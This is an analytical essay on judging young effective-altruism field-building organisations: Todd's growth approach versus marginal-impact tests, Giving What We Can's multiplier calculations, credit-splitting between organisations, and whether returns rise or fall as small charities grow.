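# Marginal Impact or Growth: How to Judge Young Effective-Altruism Field-Building Organisations

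## The 2015 argument and the terms it uses

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence and reasoning, how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Many of the charities they support help people directly, for instance by handing out malaria nets or vaccinating children. A meta-charity does good indirectly, by bringing money or people to other work. If a donor gives a dollar to a meta-charity instead of a malaria charity, the meta-charity can spend it on persuading other people to give, and the malaria charity may end up with several dollars instead of one. *EA meta is important* makes the case in roughly those terms. It is harder to establish whether a particular organisation turns one dollar into several, and donors have argued for more than ten years about how to judge this.

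Giving What We Can raises money this way. Toby Ord, Bernadette Young and Will MacAskill launched it in 2009 to persuade people to pledge at least 10% of their income, for life, to highly effective charities. According to Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income*, 11,207 people have done so. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* estimates that the organisation cost its funders $2.3 million that year and produced $16 million in value for effective charities. Dividing the value by the cost gives a giving multiplier of 7. People writing in 2015 called this multiplier a leverage ratio.

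Other meta-charities bring in people. They mostly do field-building, meaning work that increases the number, skill or connections of the people working on a problem. Staff at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, call it capacity-building. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one of its grantmakers starts with what they call the naive case, that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend into a field for the rest of that friend's career has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution. The grantmaker calls it naive because it depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and on how hard it is to change people's careers.

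80,000 Hours does this through career advice. Benjamin Todd and MacAskill founded it in 2011, and it now concentrates on risks from advanced AI (80,000 Hours, 2026). By early 2026, it had advised more than 7,500 people one-on-one, and over 3,000 had reported significantly changing their career plans because of it. MATS trains researchers by pairing fellows with experienced mentors in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. It gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing. MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

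### Four terms and one example

Dollars moved, plans changed and jobs taken are hard to compare, and some people would have given the money, changed their plans or taken the jobs anyway. Giving What We Can expects an average new pledger to donate about $100,000 over a lifetime, but after adjustments it credits its own work with only $15,000 of that.

Suppose a small fundraising charity spends $100,000 in a year, and the people it recruits give $1,000,000 to effective charities. They would have given $400,000 without it. The other $600,000 is the charity's *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation. Dividing this impact by the charity's costs gives an *average return* of 6.

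Now the charity asks a foundation for $50,000 more, to start work in a second country where interest is weaker. The staff expect this to bring in an extra $100,000, again leaving out what people would have given anyway. The *marginal return*, the amount each additional dollar brings in, is therefore 2. The foundation's *funding bar*, the lowest expected return at which it will make a grant, is 3. The foundation should refuse, even though the charity's average return would still be 4.7 after the expansion. If the charity, with the same average return of 6 last year, instead wanted the $50,000 for a new website that would bring in $400,000, the marginal return would be 8 and the foundation should make the grant.

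The gap between the two returns could be large in practice. A participant in the discussion around *You Should Donate To EA Fundraisers or Community-Builders* pointed out that Giving What We Can's marginal multiplier might be 1 or lower even while its average was 6. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* treats a marginal return below the average as the normal case. (In 2015 80,000 Hours argued that small organisations are often the exception.)

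Funding bars change, mostly with the amount of money available. GiveWell (2026), which researches global health charities, states its bar as a multiple of the good done by giving cash to people in poverty in low-income countries. It lowered the multiple from 8 to 6 in May 2026. GiveWell says it sets the bar where it expects to be able to fund everything above it, so the bar falls when more money is available. Coefficient Giving also lowered its bar in July 2026, announcing in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, up from the $50 its old bar implied. A charity can therefore miss the bar one year and clear it the next without changing.

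### A fundraiser and a summer in California

Halfway through its spring 2015 fundraiser, Giving What We Can had a quarter of the money it wanted. Its staff had told donors, in *Giving What We Can needs your help!*, that every dollar the organisation spent led to around $60 for effective charities. In the comments, Peter, a sceptic who had worked on fundraising at Charity Science, counted only money already donated, excluded one very rich donor, and got about $2.30 per dollar. Peter would still have given at that rate, but worried that the ratio might drop below 1 for the next recruits. One commenter complained that the organisation could not win, because donors thought the falling cost per member was too good to be true and would have called a rising cost diminishing returns. Another participant admitted holding back partly in the hope that other people would fill the funding gap first.

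In June, 80,000 Hours' *Donating to Giving What We Can is higher impact* (2015) defended the fundraiser, while acknowledging a likely bias because the two organisations were close affiliates. Two of its reasons for donating are slightly at odds. The first is the $60 ratio. The third is that donors should stop demanding high short-run ratios, since almost everyone who might take the pledge had not yet heard of it and Giving What We Can ought to spend heavily on growth, even if that made the next year's figures worse.

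That same month 80,000 Hours joined Y Combinator, a Californian programme that gives startups funding and three months of coaching. Companies got a $120,000 investment and nonprofits a $100,000 donation, but 80,000 Hours wrote in *What's it like being a nonprofit in Y Combinator?* (2015) that the programme otherwise treated them almost identically. Y Combinator's partners looked for a gritty team, an important problem, and traction and growth as evidence that the team could solve it. That summer its president, Sam Altman, said nonprofits "need to have an intense focus on growth", as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Silicon Valley Incubator Favors Nonprofits With Sustainable Funding*.

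The 80,000 Hours team set itself a target of growing by at least 10% a week. It wanted to increase the number of people making significant changes to their career plans, but those changes happen too slowly to guide weekly decisions, so it tracked time spent reading the website. Reading time rose from 50 hours a day at the start of the programme to 170 in the last week of July.

### Todd's argument

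Todd published his conclusions in November 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *Take the growth approach to evaluating startup nonprofits, not the marginal approach*. The June article shows that he already had at least part of the idea before the summer, but he says the summer made him more acutely aware of a mistake he had made himself. He had joined 80,000 Hours because it had a high chance of steering a couple of extra people into useful careers, and he had not thought much about what the organisation might become in ten years.

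He described two approaches. The marginal approach, or marginal-impact test, judges an organisation by the measured good it has done per dollar and by whether the next dollar will do as well. The growth approach, or growth test, judges it by its growth rate, the size of its market, its product and its team. (He turned these into six questions for donors.) Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this:

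1. A donor wants the project that will do the most good per dollar in the long run.
2. Most of that good comes from a few very big successes. Todd expected the results of new organisations to follow a log-normal or power-law distribution, in which a handful of outcomes dwarf all the rest.
3. A future big success can look bad, or merely decent, on its early figures. Google had no revenue in its first two years. GiveWell at first cost more than it moved to charities, and by 2012 it was moving about $10 per dollar of cost, which is good but not amazing. It was then about to become the partner of Good Ventures, a foundation with thousands of times more money than GiveWell had moved up to that point.
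4. So for a young organisation, growth, market, product and team are better guides than last year's return.
5. Many donors in effective altruism nevertheless judge fast-growing startups by last year's return.
6. They therefore back the wrong projects and pay too little for growth, and the movement will end up with "lots of small organisations, but no big wins".

A companion article, 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming 'declining returns' in small charities*, made the same prediction but started from the claim that extra money often does more in a small organisation. Todd also thought the wrong test distorted how organisations spend their time and when they hire.

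The weakest step in Todd's argument is the inference from the early figures of Google and GiveWell that the growth test is better. He picked both with hindsight, knowing they had succeeded. Their figures show that a donor who insisted on a good ratio from the start would have missed them, but not that a donor looking at growth and team would have found them, or how many failures that donor would have funded along the way. Peter Hurford made this objection in 2017, in *Can we apply start up investing principles to non profits*, arguing that the fact that some lottery tickets win is no reason to buy them. Any way of choosing will pass over some good projects and fund some bad ones, and Hurford thought nobody had published enough analysis of how to balance the two errors. Todd had already conceded part of the point, writing that the growth approach makes accurate assessment harder and makes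 it easier for donors to fall for a project with no impact and a good story about the future.

His description of donors rests mostly on his own impressions, and he said it was not obvious that the community was making these mistakes. The spring fundraiser supports his description fairly well. He said donors fixated on how robust the multiplier was and whether it would last, and Peter's comment was about exactly those two things. But people in the same thread were already replying that most of the value lay in long-term growth. By the end of the year, Giving What We Can's staff were telling donors in *Giving What We Can needs your help this Christmas* that the most relevant considerations were the organisation's track record and plans for growth. They also gave the multiplier, which was now $103 per dollar.

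Todd stood to gain if donors took his advice, because he ran a young, growing nonprofit that had just spent a summer preparing to pitch for donations on the strength of its growth. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and his organisation, 80,000 Hours, continued to report the older kind of evidence. For the year to May 2016, it reported that its cost per career change, adjusted for impact, had fallen from £730 to £354.

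### Where the habit came from, and who could keep it

Todd guessed that donors had learned the marginal approach from global health. Effective altruists had put much of their early effort into charities with strong evidence behind them, where a dollar buys a known quantity of something, such as malaria nets or years of healthy life. When a large programme repeats the same operation every year, last year's cost per net is a good guide to next year's. Todd thought the approach was right for such programmes and for big, stable companies like Coca-Cola, but that it was a mistake to apply it to an organisation with a handful of staff that was doubling in size.

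He did not think everyone had made this mistake. GiveWell applied the marginal approach to its top charities, but by his account it would not have judged a startup that way, and it had first recommended the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly partly for its growth potential. The view he found most defensible was that people with little time should keep using the marginal approach or give to the charities GiveWell recommends. They could leave startups to "angel" donors. These donors are the charitable counterpart of people who invest early in companies, and they have the time and expertise to assess a team.

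GiveWell (2009) had made almost the same distinction six years earlier. It argued that a casual donor choosing a charity is like a car buyer who knows little about cars and does better with a name brand. It also argued that experimental charities should start small and build a track record before they ask the public for money. This suggests another explanation for the habit Todd noticed. Some donors may have asked for last year's ratio because they had no good way to tell a promising team from a merely confident one, which made the request reasonable.

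### Two questions inside one test

Todd's marginal approach has two steps. The donor first finds out which project did the most good per dollar, net of costs, over the past year, and then asks whether returns will stay at that level at the margin. Only the second step concerns the margin, because the first measures a past average.

So the name covers two separate choices: whether to look at past or future results, and whether to look at the average dollar or the next one. In the example above, the charity's past average was 6, but the foundation needed the future marginal return, which was 2 for the second country and 8 for the website. Measuring the past average more carefully would not have shown which of these returns to expect. A donor who distrusts last year's multiplier because the charity has since changed needs a forecast, but if the concern is that an average can hide weak recent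 recruitment, the donor needs to know what the most recent spending brought in.

People on both sides knew the difference between average and marginal returns. The June article gave the historical ratio, then referred readers to a separate marginal estimate in Giving What We Can's prospectus, which was higher. Today Giving What We Can warns in the summary of its evaluation that its multiplier measures average historical cost-effectiveness, "not future or marginal returns". But the name "marginal approach" hides this distinction and wrongly suggests that growth-minded donors don't care about the margin. Someone who pays for a young charity's growth is also betting on what the next dollar will do, but counts the results over ten years instead of one.

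Both tests are meant to find the project that does the most long-run good per dollar, and Todd called them "rules of thumb" for doing so. They differ over what best predicts that good. An earlier evaluation by Giving What We Can makes a similar distinction, saying that the ultimate goal is to maximise impact, not to get the highest multiplier on a small budget. A funding bar doesn't favour either test, because it applies to expected returns however the funder estimates them. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* treats a near-certain return of 3,000 and a one-in-ten chance of 30,000 as equally good ways to clear its bar. Two donors can agree on that arithmetic and still disagree about whether a young charity's growth rate is evidence that its chance is one in ten rather than one in a thousand.

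## How funders calculate marginal impact

A funder applying the marginal-impact test to a fundraising charity usually starts from its giving multiplier. The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to choose the inputs, and most of them are survey answers or educated guesses. Giving What We Can publishes its choices in unusual detail. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) takes more than a hundred pages to get from the organisation's donation records to a multiplier of 6, and the main steps make a good worked example.

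### From money moved to money caused

In 2023 and 2024, people who had taken one of the organisation's pledges recorded $66.7 million in donations, and other donors gave $23.2 million through its website. Both totals already leave out the very largest donors. Whitfield multiplied each total by three numbers:

| | Pledge donations | Other donations |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded donations | $66.7 million | $23.2 million |
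| Correction for incomplete records | × 1.14 | × 1.08 |
| Share going to highly effective charities | × 0.77 | × 0.997 |
| Share that Giving What We Can caused | × 0.33 | × 0.28 |
| Donations caused | $19.3 million | $7.0 million |

The records needed correcting because pledgers don't log everything they give, and for part of the period the database missed gifts of shares and some other kinds of donation.

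The second number is about the quality of the charities. Whitfield counted a donation in full if the charity met a standard, such as a recommendation from GiveWell or a similar evaluator, and as zero if not. This is crude because it gives no credit for moving a donor from a good charity to a much better one. The result also depends on the standard. If Whitfield had counted only the charities that Giving What We Can recommended, the pledgers' share would have been 50% instead of 77%.

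The third number reduces the estimate most, because it implies that about two-thirds of the pledge money would have reached effective charities anyway. The evidence for it is what donors say. *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* (Whitfield, 2025) suggests asking them what percentage of their giving would have happened if they had never come across the organisation. Donors may overstate the influence of an organisation they like, and those it influenced least may not reply. Whitfield assumed that Giving What We Can had half as much influence on people who didn't answer the survey as on those who did, but admitted having no strong reason for choosing half.

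Big donors are a particular problem because a few of them can supply much of the money, and they tend to say the organisation influenced them less. The largest pledgers whom Whitfield kept in the calculation attributed about 14% of their giving to Giving What We Can, compared with 37% for everyone else. Whitfield also wrote to nine of the largest donors without a pledge. Five replied, and only one had given more because of Giving What We Can, about $4,000 more. Whitfield therefore excluded every donor without a pledge who had given $140,000 or more in a year, which removed about $20 million, or 45% of the non-pledge money.

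Headline figures from other organisations may stop well before this point. Founders Pledge, whose members commit part of their future wealth to charity, reports that in 2025 it directed $16.90 to its high-impact funding opportunities for every dollar donated to it. If 30% of that money were counterfactual, the figure would be about 5. (The 30% is only an illustration, borrowed from other fundraisers.)

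This kind of borrowing is common enough that the toolkit recommends it to organisations without their own surveys. That is sensible for a charity with few donors to ask, but it means that several charities' multipliers can be wrong in the same direction. The toolkit lists past estimates of between 26% and 32% for Giving What We Can and its German counterpart Effektiv Spenden, as well as an outside estimate of 50% from the research group CEARCH. CEARCH thought pledgers overstated their donations and cut the recorded total by 22%, whereas Giving What We Can's 2020–2022 evaluation had raised it by 27% and claimed credit for 30% of that higher total. Although the two evaluators disagreed about both inputs, they attributed almost the same share of recorded pledge money to the organisation, 39% and 38%.

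### Donations that haven't happened yet

A pledge is supposed to last until retirement, so most of the money from a new pledger arrives long after the year in which the organisation paid to recruit them. Whitfield therefore calculated the value of pledges in two ways. The first, which produced the $19.3 million above, credits the organisation with donations when they arrive, including those from people who pledged years ago. The second credits it, when someone signs, with everything that person is expected to give.

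This takes a forecast. Among recent pledgers who record any donations, the average is about $8,500 a year, and Whitfield assumed that this would stay constant. The share of pledgers who record anything falls quickly, and Whitfield fitted a curve to it, where *t* is the number of years since the pledge:

share recording in year *t* = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52ᵗ

The curve starts at 59%, drops to 44% after one year and 29% after five, and then hardly changes. Over 35 years the average pledger records about ten years' worth of donations, or $88,000. Whitfield also discounted future donations by 3.5% a year, a rate from UK government guidance, because a charity that gets money sooner can use or invest it sooner. A dollar given in year 35 counts for about 30 cents. Discounting brings the $88,000 down to $53,000, and the same three adjustments as before reduce that to about $15,400.

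Giving What We Can gained 1,347 of these pledgers over the two years, after subtracting those who withdrew. They were worth $20.8 million by this method, and shorter trial pledges added $0.8 million, for a total of $21.6 million. Adding that total to the $19.3 million would count the same donations twice, once when the pledge was signed and again when the money arrived, so Whitfield took the average of the two figures, $20.4 million.

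The forecast is the least reliable part of the calculation because it extrapolates from about ten years of data to 35 years. Some people who stop recording donations may still be giving, although a small follow-up survey suggested that many are not. In *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, Vasco Grilo tried three other models of future giving, using only the signing method, and got multipliers between 8.3 and 9.2.

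### Dividing by cost

With the $7.0 million from other donors, the total comes to $27.5 million. Whitfield made one more deduction before dividing. The staff could have had other jobs and given some of their pay to charity, and Whitfield assumed that they would have earned twice as much and donated half of it. That comes to exactly their present pay. Since Whitfield also treated all of the organisation's spending as pay, the deduction equals its total costs, $3.9 million:

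(27.5 − 3.9) ÷ 3.9 = 6.0

The deduction therefore takes exactly 1 off the multiplier, whatever the charity achieves. It matters much more in the sceptical version of the calculation, where Whitfield gave every uncertain input the value a reasonable sceptic might choose. There the staff would have earned four times as much, and the multiplier is 0.9, so funders would have done slightly better by giving directly to the effective charities. Without the deduction it would be 2.9, so whether the sceptical case is a loss or a decent return depends mostly on what fundraisers would do in other jobs. Whitfield thought it very unlikely that every input was wrong in the same direction, which seems right, but some outside reviewers of the method thought even the milder assumption about pay overstated what the staff could earn.

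### Giving What We Can's multiplier since 2015

Giving What We Can's early multipliers were much higher, but the $60 per dollar cited in its spring 2015 fundraiser was a long-run forecast. Giving What We Can (2015) estimated that it had already moved about $6 for every dollar spent. Another estimate from that year was $8, or over $50 with future donations included. The $103 in its Christmas appeal already accounted for discounting and for what people would have given anyway.

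All the large figures depended on donations that had not yet been made. The spreadsheet behind Giving What We Can's "realistic" scenario for 2015 assumed that donations would come to 1.17 times the amount pledged, and that 51% of the money would not have been given otherwise. The equivalent of that 51% is now 33%. The old and new spreadsheets have different structures, so a line-by-line comparison can't explain the whole fall, but the gap between $6 and $60 shows how much the 2015 estimate relied on the forecast.

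The multiplier fell from 30 for 2020–2022 to 6 for 2023–2024. Part of the fall came from two changes in method, neither of which means that the organisation had become less effective. The earlier evaluation had assumed that average giving per pledger stays level over time, but newer data showed it declining, which helped lower the estimated value of a pledge from $24,000 to $15,000. Whitfield was also stricter about large donors without a pledge, and thought the earlier evaluation had probably overstated the organisation's effect on them.

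The rest of the fall reflected real changes in pledges and costs. New pledges fell from about 1,200 a year to 700, and annual costs rose from $760,000 to $2 million. Whitfield calculated that the multiplier would have been about 17 if costs had stayed the same, so the extra spending accounts for 11 of the 24 points by which it fell. Some of that spending was a one-off cost of separating from a parent organisation, and some was investment in growth that had not yet produced results. Last year's multiplier includes both as if they were ordinary costs of raising money.

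The multiplier rose to 7 in the latest evaluation, which covers 2025 and came out in mid-2026. Giving What We Can attributes the rise mainly to recruiting 24% more new lifetime pledgers and 43% more trial pledgers than the year before. The method also changed again. People stopped giving sooner than the previous model assumed, but those who stayed gave more over time. These two corrections roughly cancelled out, so the value of a lifetime pledge stayed at about $15,000. The value of a trial pledge more than doubled, to $5,000, because trial pledgers who go on to make the lifetime pledge are much more likely to keep it.

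### Coefficient Giving and the last part of the budget

Coefficient Giving uses multipliers like these to choose grants. In 2025 it ran its first open call for organisations that raise money for effective charities, and received about 40 applications. According to Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026), the ten organisations it funded moved about $14 million that year, with an average return of roughly 5 after adjustments for quality and counterfactual impact. Its whole effective-giving portfolio moved about $300 million, at an average of 5 to 6. (The $14 million is the figure before adjustment, so dividing it by 5 would overstate what the ten organisations cost.)

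These are averages, but a funder deciding whether to make a grant bigger needs to know what the extra money would achieve. Coefficient Giving often pays for only part of a mature organisation's budget, to encourage it to find other donors. In the comments on the announcement, one person said they had met several people who concluded that the unfunded part must be worth little. Melanie Basnak, who works on the programme at Coefficient Giving, replied that this was a mistake. The staff estimate each multiplier over the organisation's full projected budget, including the part they expect others to pay for, and fund the organisation only if that estimate is above their bar.

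Grilo pointed out that this doesn't settle the matter. Take an organisation with a budget of $1 million. The first $800,000 has a multiplier of 10 and brings in $8 million. The next $100,000 brings in nothing. The last $100,000 has a multiplier of −1, so it loses $100,000 of donations, perhaps because an aggressive campaign annoys existing donors. The organisation brings in $7.9 million in total, so its average multiplier is 7.9, comfortably above any bar Coefficient Giving is likely to use. But if a funder cut the last $200,000, the organisation would raise slightly more for charity.

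Grilo did not think a negative return was realistic, but wondered whether the real marginal multiplier might be close to 1. The published averages can't rule that out. An organisation with an average multiplier of 6 could be getting 1 from the last tenth of its budget and about 6.6 from the rest.

Basnak acknowledged that relying mostly on averages might be a limitation, but gave several reasons for it. Coefficient Giving ideally provides around half of a grantee's funding, though for many newer grantees it provides 70% to 100%, and Basnak argued that the distinction between average and marginal impact matters less for such a dominant funder. That holds if an organisation would close without the grant, because the funder is then choosing between the whole budget and nothing, and the average is the correct figure. But even a sole funder has to decide how large the grant should be, and in Grilo's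 example it would waste the same $200,000.

The other reasons are more practical. Most of these organisations are small and spend most of their money on staff, so the next dollar pays for a particular person, such as an adviser to very rich donors, who may bring in more per dollar than the existing team. Coefficient Giving's staff look at individual hires where they can. Basnak also thought more detailed analysis was not a priority, because most grantees were cost-effective enough and filling a gap of 10% to 50% in their budgets was a good enough use of money. Outsiders can't check that judgement because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish its assessments of grantees. It has done more marginal analysis where it provided a small part of an organisation's funding, and expects to do more when a grantee asks for a large increase.

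Estimating marginal impact directly is difficult. CEARCH estimated a marginal figure of about 13 for Giving What We Can in 2025, while the organisation's own staff expected it to be much closer to the average. The staff have not modelled it, partly because the answer would change as soon as more funding arrived. Another way is to wait for spending to rise and see how impact changes. In a comment on *GWWC’s 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Grilo suggested using 2026 for this, since the organisation is spending more.

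A small fall in the average multiplier could conceal a much larger fall at the margin. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* sets a target average multiplier of 6. Suppose the organisation exactly meets that target and spends $3.3 million in 2026, $1 million more than in 2025. It would then produce $19.8 million, compared with $16 million in 2025, so the extra $1 million would have brought in only $3.8 million. A marginal multiplier of 3.8 might still be worth funding. The comparison could also understate the effect of the new spending. Another commenter thought outreach might take more than a year to produce pledges, so the results might not appear before the 2028 report, and Whitfield agreed that there could be a lag.

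### When two organisations claim the same donor

All these calculations estimate what would have happened without one organisation, assuming that the others carried on. The impacts calculated for each organisation can therefore add up to more than the donation. Suppose someone gives $1,000 because Giving What We Can persuaded them to pledge and GiveWell persuaded them that a particular charity was worth it, and they would have given nothing if either had been missing. Each organisation then has a counterfactual impact of $1,000.

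Whitfield accepts this and counts such donations in full. Giving What We Can should put as much effort into this donor as $1,000 of donations justifies, because GiveWell exists whatever Giving What We Can does. The full figure is correct for that decision, but it can mislead a funder who pays for both organisations. If each spent $600 on the donor, each could report a multiplier of 1.7, but the funder would have spent $1,200 to raise $1,000.

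Some people would rather have shares that add up to the donation. The best-known way to calculate them is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. You imagine the organisations arriving one at a time, note how much each adds when it arrives, and average over every possible order. In the example above, whichever organisation arrives first adds nothing and the second adds $1,000, so each gets $500. The table compares the two methods in this case and two others, all with a donation of $1,000:

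| What the donor would have done | Counterfactual impact: GiveWell / Giving What We Can | Shapley value: GiveWell / Giving What We Can |
|---|---|---|
| Given nothing unless both existed | $1,000 / $1,000 | $500 / $500 |
| Given $1,000 if either existed | $0 / $0 | $500 / $500 |
| Given $400 with GiveWell alone, nothing with Giving What We Can alone | $1,000 / $600 | $700 / $300 |

The Shapley values always add up to $1,000, which makes them better for dividing credit for past donations, but they are worse for deciding what to fund next. In the second row, Giving What We Can gets $500 of credit for a donor who would have given the same amount without it, so a funder who knew that GiveWell was staying open would gain nothing by also funding Giving What We Can.

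Giving What We Can uses a simpler split with the partner organisations that recruit pledgers for it. It attributes $15,000 to a lifetime pledge. Whoever recruits the pledger should claim $10,000 of that, and Giving What We Can claims the other $5,000 for keeping the pledger giving over the following decades. Whitfield says these shares are subjective, and chose them to be easy to use and to give everyone reasonable incentives. The split stops recruiters from claiming money that depends on someone else's later work, but it doesn't address the overlap with GiveWell.

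A funder can also ask how the total changes instead of dividing credit. Founders Pledge's report on giving multipliers takes a similar approach, treating funders as one community that wants to do the most good and agrees about which opportunities are best. This approach includes an effect missing from both columns of the table. If a fundraiser sends $20 to a charity that other funders would have supported anyway, the charity may end up with no extra money, and the gain is whatever those funders do with the $20 they no longer need to give.

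## Whether extra money does more or less in a small organisation

A funder who knows only a charity's average multiplier has to guess how much good the next dollar will do. The usual guess is diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before. The main argument for this is that an organisation funds its best opportunities first, so later money goes to whatever remains. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) lists diminishing returns among the features a good model of a charity should normally have.

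Todd thought people in effective altruism applied the idea far too early. In his companion article for 80,000 Hours, he complained that they stated as if it were obvious that a charity's fifth employee would achieve less than its fourth. He listed several forces that push the other way while an organisation is small:

- **Specialisation.** In a one-person charity the same person does the marketing, makes the product and runs the office. A larger one can hire someone good at each.
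- **Fixed costs.** Registering a charity takes about the same time whatever its size, so a bigger charity spreads that cost over more work.
- **Physical effects.** An office twice as large costs less than twice as much to heat. Todd's rule of thumb was that doubling capacity raises capital costs by only 50%. (This probably matters little to five people with laptops.)
- **Social proof.** An idea with 1,000 public supporters seems less weird than one with ten, which makes the next person easier to persuade.

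As the organisation grows, these gains run out. It also starts to saturate its market and become bureaucratic. The return on each extra pound therefore rises and then falls, so a graph of total output against spending is S-shaped.

Companies go through the same stages, but competition pushes them through. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a firm with rising returns can expand, undercut its rivals and take their customers, so the firms that remain have usually grown until their returns are flat or falling. A charity with rising returns can expand only if donors notice and send more money, and many donors won't. One reply to the post defended diminishing returns with evidence from scientific research and political lobbying, but that evidence covers whole fields and is a weak guide to returns in an organisation with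 five staff.

### Telling where an organisation is on the curve

Todd guessed that returns to extra staff were still rising at Giving What We Can, which then employed five people. Its membership had doubled in 2014, and it had reached a tiny share of its potential market. Fundraising drives and annual evaluations took up staff time that would not grow with membership, and the organisation was looking for a specialist to lead its growth. The cost of each new member was also falling.

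Most of these are reasons to expect rising returns. Only the falling cost per member is a measurement, and it is an average. *Concave and convex altruism* gives the example of a photographer who has to travel to an office and set up equipment before taking any pictures. The average cost per photo falls with each one taken, even if each takes as much work as the last. A falling average cost shows that the latest unit cost less than the average, but the cost of the next one could already be rising.

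Changes over several years are even harder to interpret, because the S-curve compares different budgets at one time, whereas organisations also learn over the years. 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that its cost per plan change, adjusted for impact, had fallen fourfold in four years, and credited both learning and economies of scale. It estimated the marginal cost at about £250. Its best evidence was one new employee, whose weekly workshops had produced plan changes for about £210 each. Given the estimate, the staff thought they were underspending and planned to spend more until the marginal cost began to rise.

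Whether 80,000 Hours had reached diminishing returns in 2017 depends on how much weight you give to eleven people. Its new scale gave ten people's career changes 100 points each and one person's 1,000. On this scale, the year's points doubled and the cost per point stayed flat, which implies that costs had roughly doubled too. Without those top categories, points rose by only 31%. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong* describes estimating the return on the last dollar by dividing the latest change in results by the latest change in costs. By this method, the extra money was as productive as earlier money on the new scale, but only about a third as productive on the old one. On either scale, some of the year's spending may have produced results later. The next annual review, by 80,000 Hours (2018), included a section on why the points had not grown in 2018.

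Funders have to make the same judgement in advance. Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors, offered to match donations to Giving What We Can from December 2023. They expected Giving What We Can's multiplier to fall only slightly, because growth in the number of donors would offset lower returns from marketing to each one. Instead, the multiplier fell from 30 to 6 for 2023–2024, partly because recruitment slowed.

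### Fundraising in Antarctica

When Coefficient Giving published its 2026 plans for funding such organisations, a commenter called Kestrel worked through an invented case. Effective Giving Antarctica, which encourages residents to donate to effective charities, needs a website and spends the rest of its money on social media advertising. With a basic website, which costs £10,000, each pound of advertising raises £4. With a much better website, which costs £100,000, each pound raises £6.

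| Total budget | Raised with the basic website | Raised with the better website |
|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | £190,000 × 4 = £760,000 (3.8 per pound) | £100,000 × 6 = £600,000 (3 per pound) |
| £500,000 | £490,000 × 4 = £1,960,000 (3.9 per pound) | £400,000 × 6 = £2,400,000 (4.8 per pound) |

With £200,000 the charity should build the basic website, and with £500,000 the better one. It would raise £760,000 on the smaller budget and £2,400,000 on the larger. The extra £300,000 therefore brings in £1,640,000, or about £5.50 per pound, well above the charity's original average of £3.80.

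Part of the difference comes from a fixed cost, like the photographer's set-up time. If the charity kept its basic website, the next pound would raise £4 while the average was still £3.80, because the website is already paid for. The rest comes from switching to the other website. The two websites raise the same amount at a budget of £280,000. Below that, an extra pound raises £4, and above it £6.

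Kestrel offered the case in reply to Grilo, who had argued that marginal returns must fall if an organisation pays for its most cost-effective activities first. The Antarctic charity picks the best plan at every budget, yet its returns rise because it can't buy the £6 advertising until someone has paid for the website. Kestrel accepted that other factors would tend to lower returns in practice, since Antarctica has few residents and they would get sick of the adverts.

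### Grilo's reply

Grilo found the example helpful but thought it undervalued the early money. The first £10,000 raises almost nothing by itself, because it pays for a website nobody visits. But he argued that much of the value of funding the charity at that stage is that it becomes more likely to reach the better website. Similarly, he said, people who bought solar panels when they were expensive cut emissions at a high price but also helped make later panels cheap. Grilo thinks that if early money gets credit for everything it makes possible, the marginal return at any one time still falls as spending rises.

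Kestrel replied that the multipliers organisations publish leave out such benefits, for instance having a stable organisation to fund next year.

On the example itself, I can't find a fact that the two disagree about.

Both would say that raising the budget from £200,000 to £500,000 brings in another £1,640,000 that year, however much credit the first £200,000 gets. A donor deciding whether to enlarge the charity needs that figure, but one deciding whether to start it should count Grilo's way, because starting the charity makes its later growth possible. His general claim depends on the factual assumption that early money makes the later strategy reasonably likely. If the charity had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of ever growing past £280,000, the first grant would get very little extra credit, and the later money would still have the higher return.

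They did disagree about real organisations. Grilo would have been a bit surprised if the marginal multiplier of Coefficient Giving's grantees were as high as 5, because the funder would then be missing a lot of impact by not expanding faster. Kestrel thought the funder was missing that impact, and guessed that it feared looking like a billionaire's foundation that paid fundraisers instead of helping the poor. Basnak gave other reasons for not expanding faster. The programme also wants to fund careers organisations, which have fewer alternative donors, and she thought it would be irresponsible to become the sole or nearly sole funder of most grantees.

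### One hire at a time

Basnak also doubted that small organisations pay for their best opportunities first. A charity with two full-time staff may wait years to hire its first marketer, because it is hard to justify spending a tight budget on marketing that may not work. Coefficient Giving therefore plans to offer existing grantees extra money for experiments, and it pays a marketing firm, Good Impressions, to help them for free.

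This account of how lean charities behave is plausible, but it is based on a grantmaker's experience and includes no figures. The same plan acknowledges that marginal returns at mature grantees may be lower than they were in their early stages.

A similar argument had gone wrong in 2017, in the discussion of the Oxford Prioritisation Project's *A model of 80,000 Hours*. The model's author had argued that the marginal return had to be above the average, because 80,000 Hours could spend extra money on higher salaries and a nicer office, which would attract more experienced and productive staff. A commenter pointed out that costs would rise too. If an organisation spends 50% more and gets 30% more done, for instance, each extra pound achieves only 60% as much as the average pound did before. The commenter also asked why 80,000 Hours didn't cut its less effective activities to pay for these changes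 if the opportunity was so good.

The author largely conceded, adding that an organisation probably makes better use of money it expects than of money that arrives after it has met its fundraising target. Someone from 80,000 Hours agreed that the organisation had reached the higher end of its target, so new donations probably did less than those from earlier in the year. At worst, it would save the money and raise less the next year. They also thought the cost per plan change might well keep falling in 2017. This is compatible with their first point, which was about a surprise donation within a year, because it compares one year's whole budget with the next.

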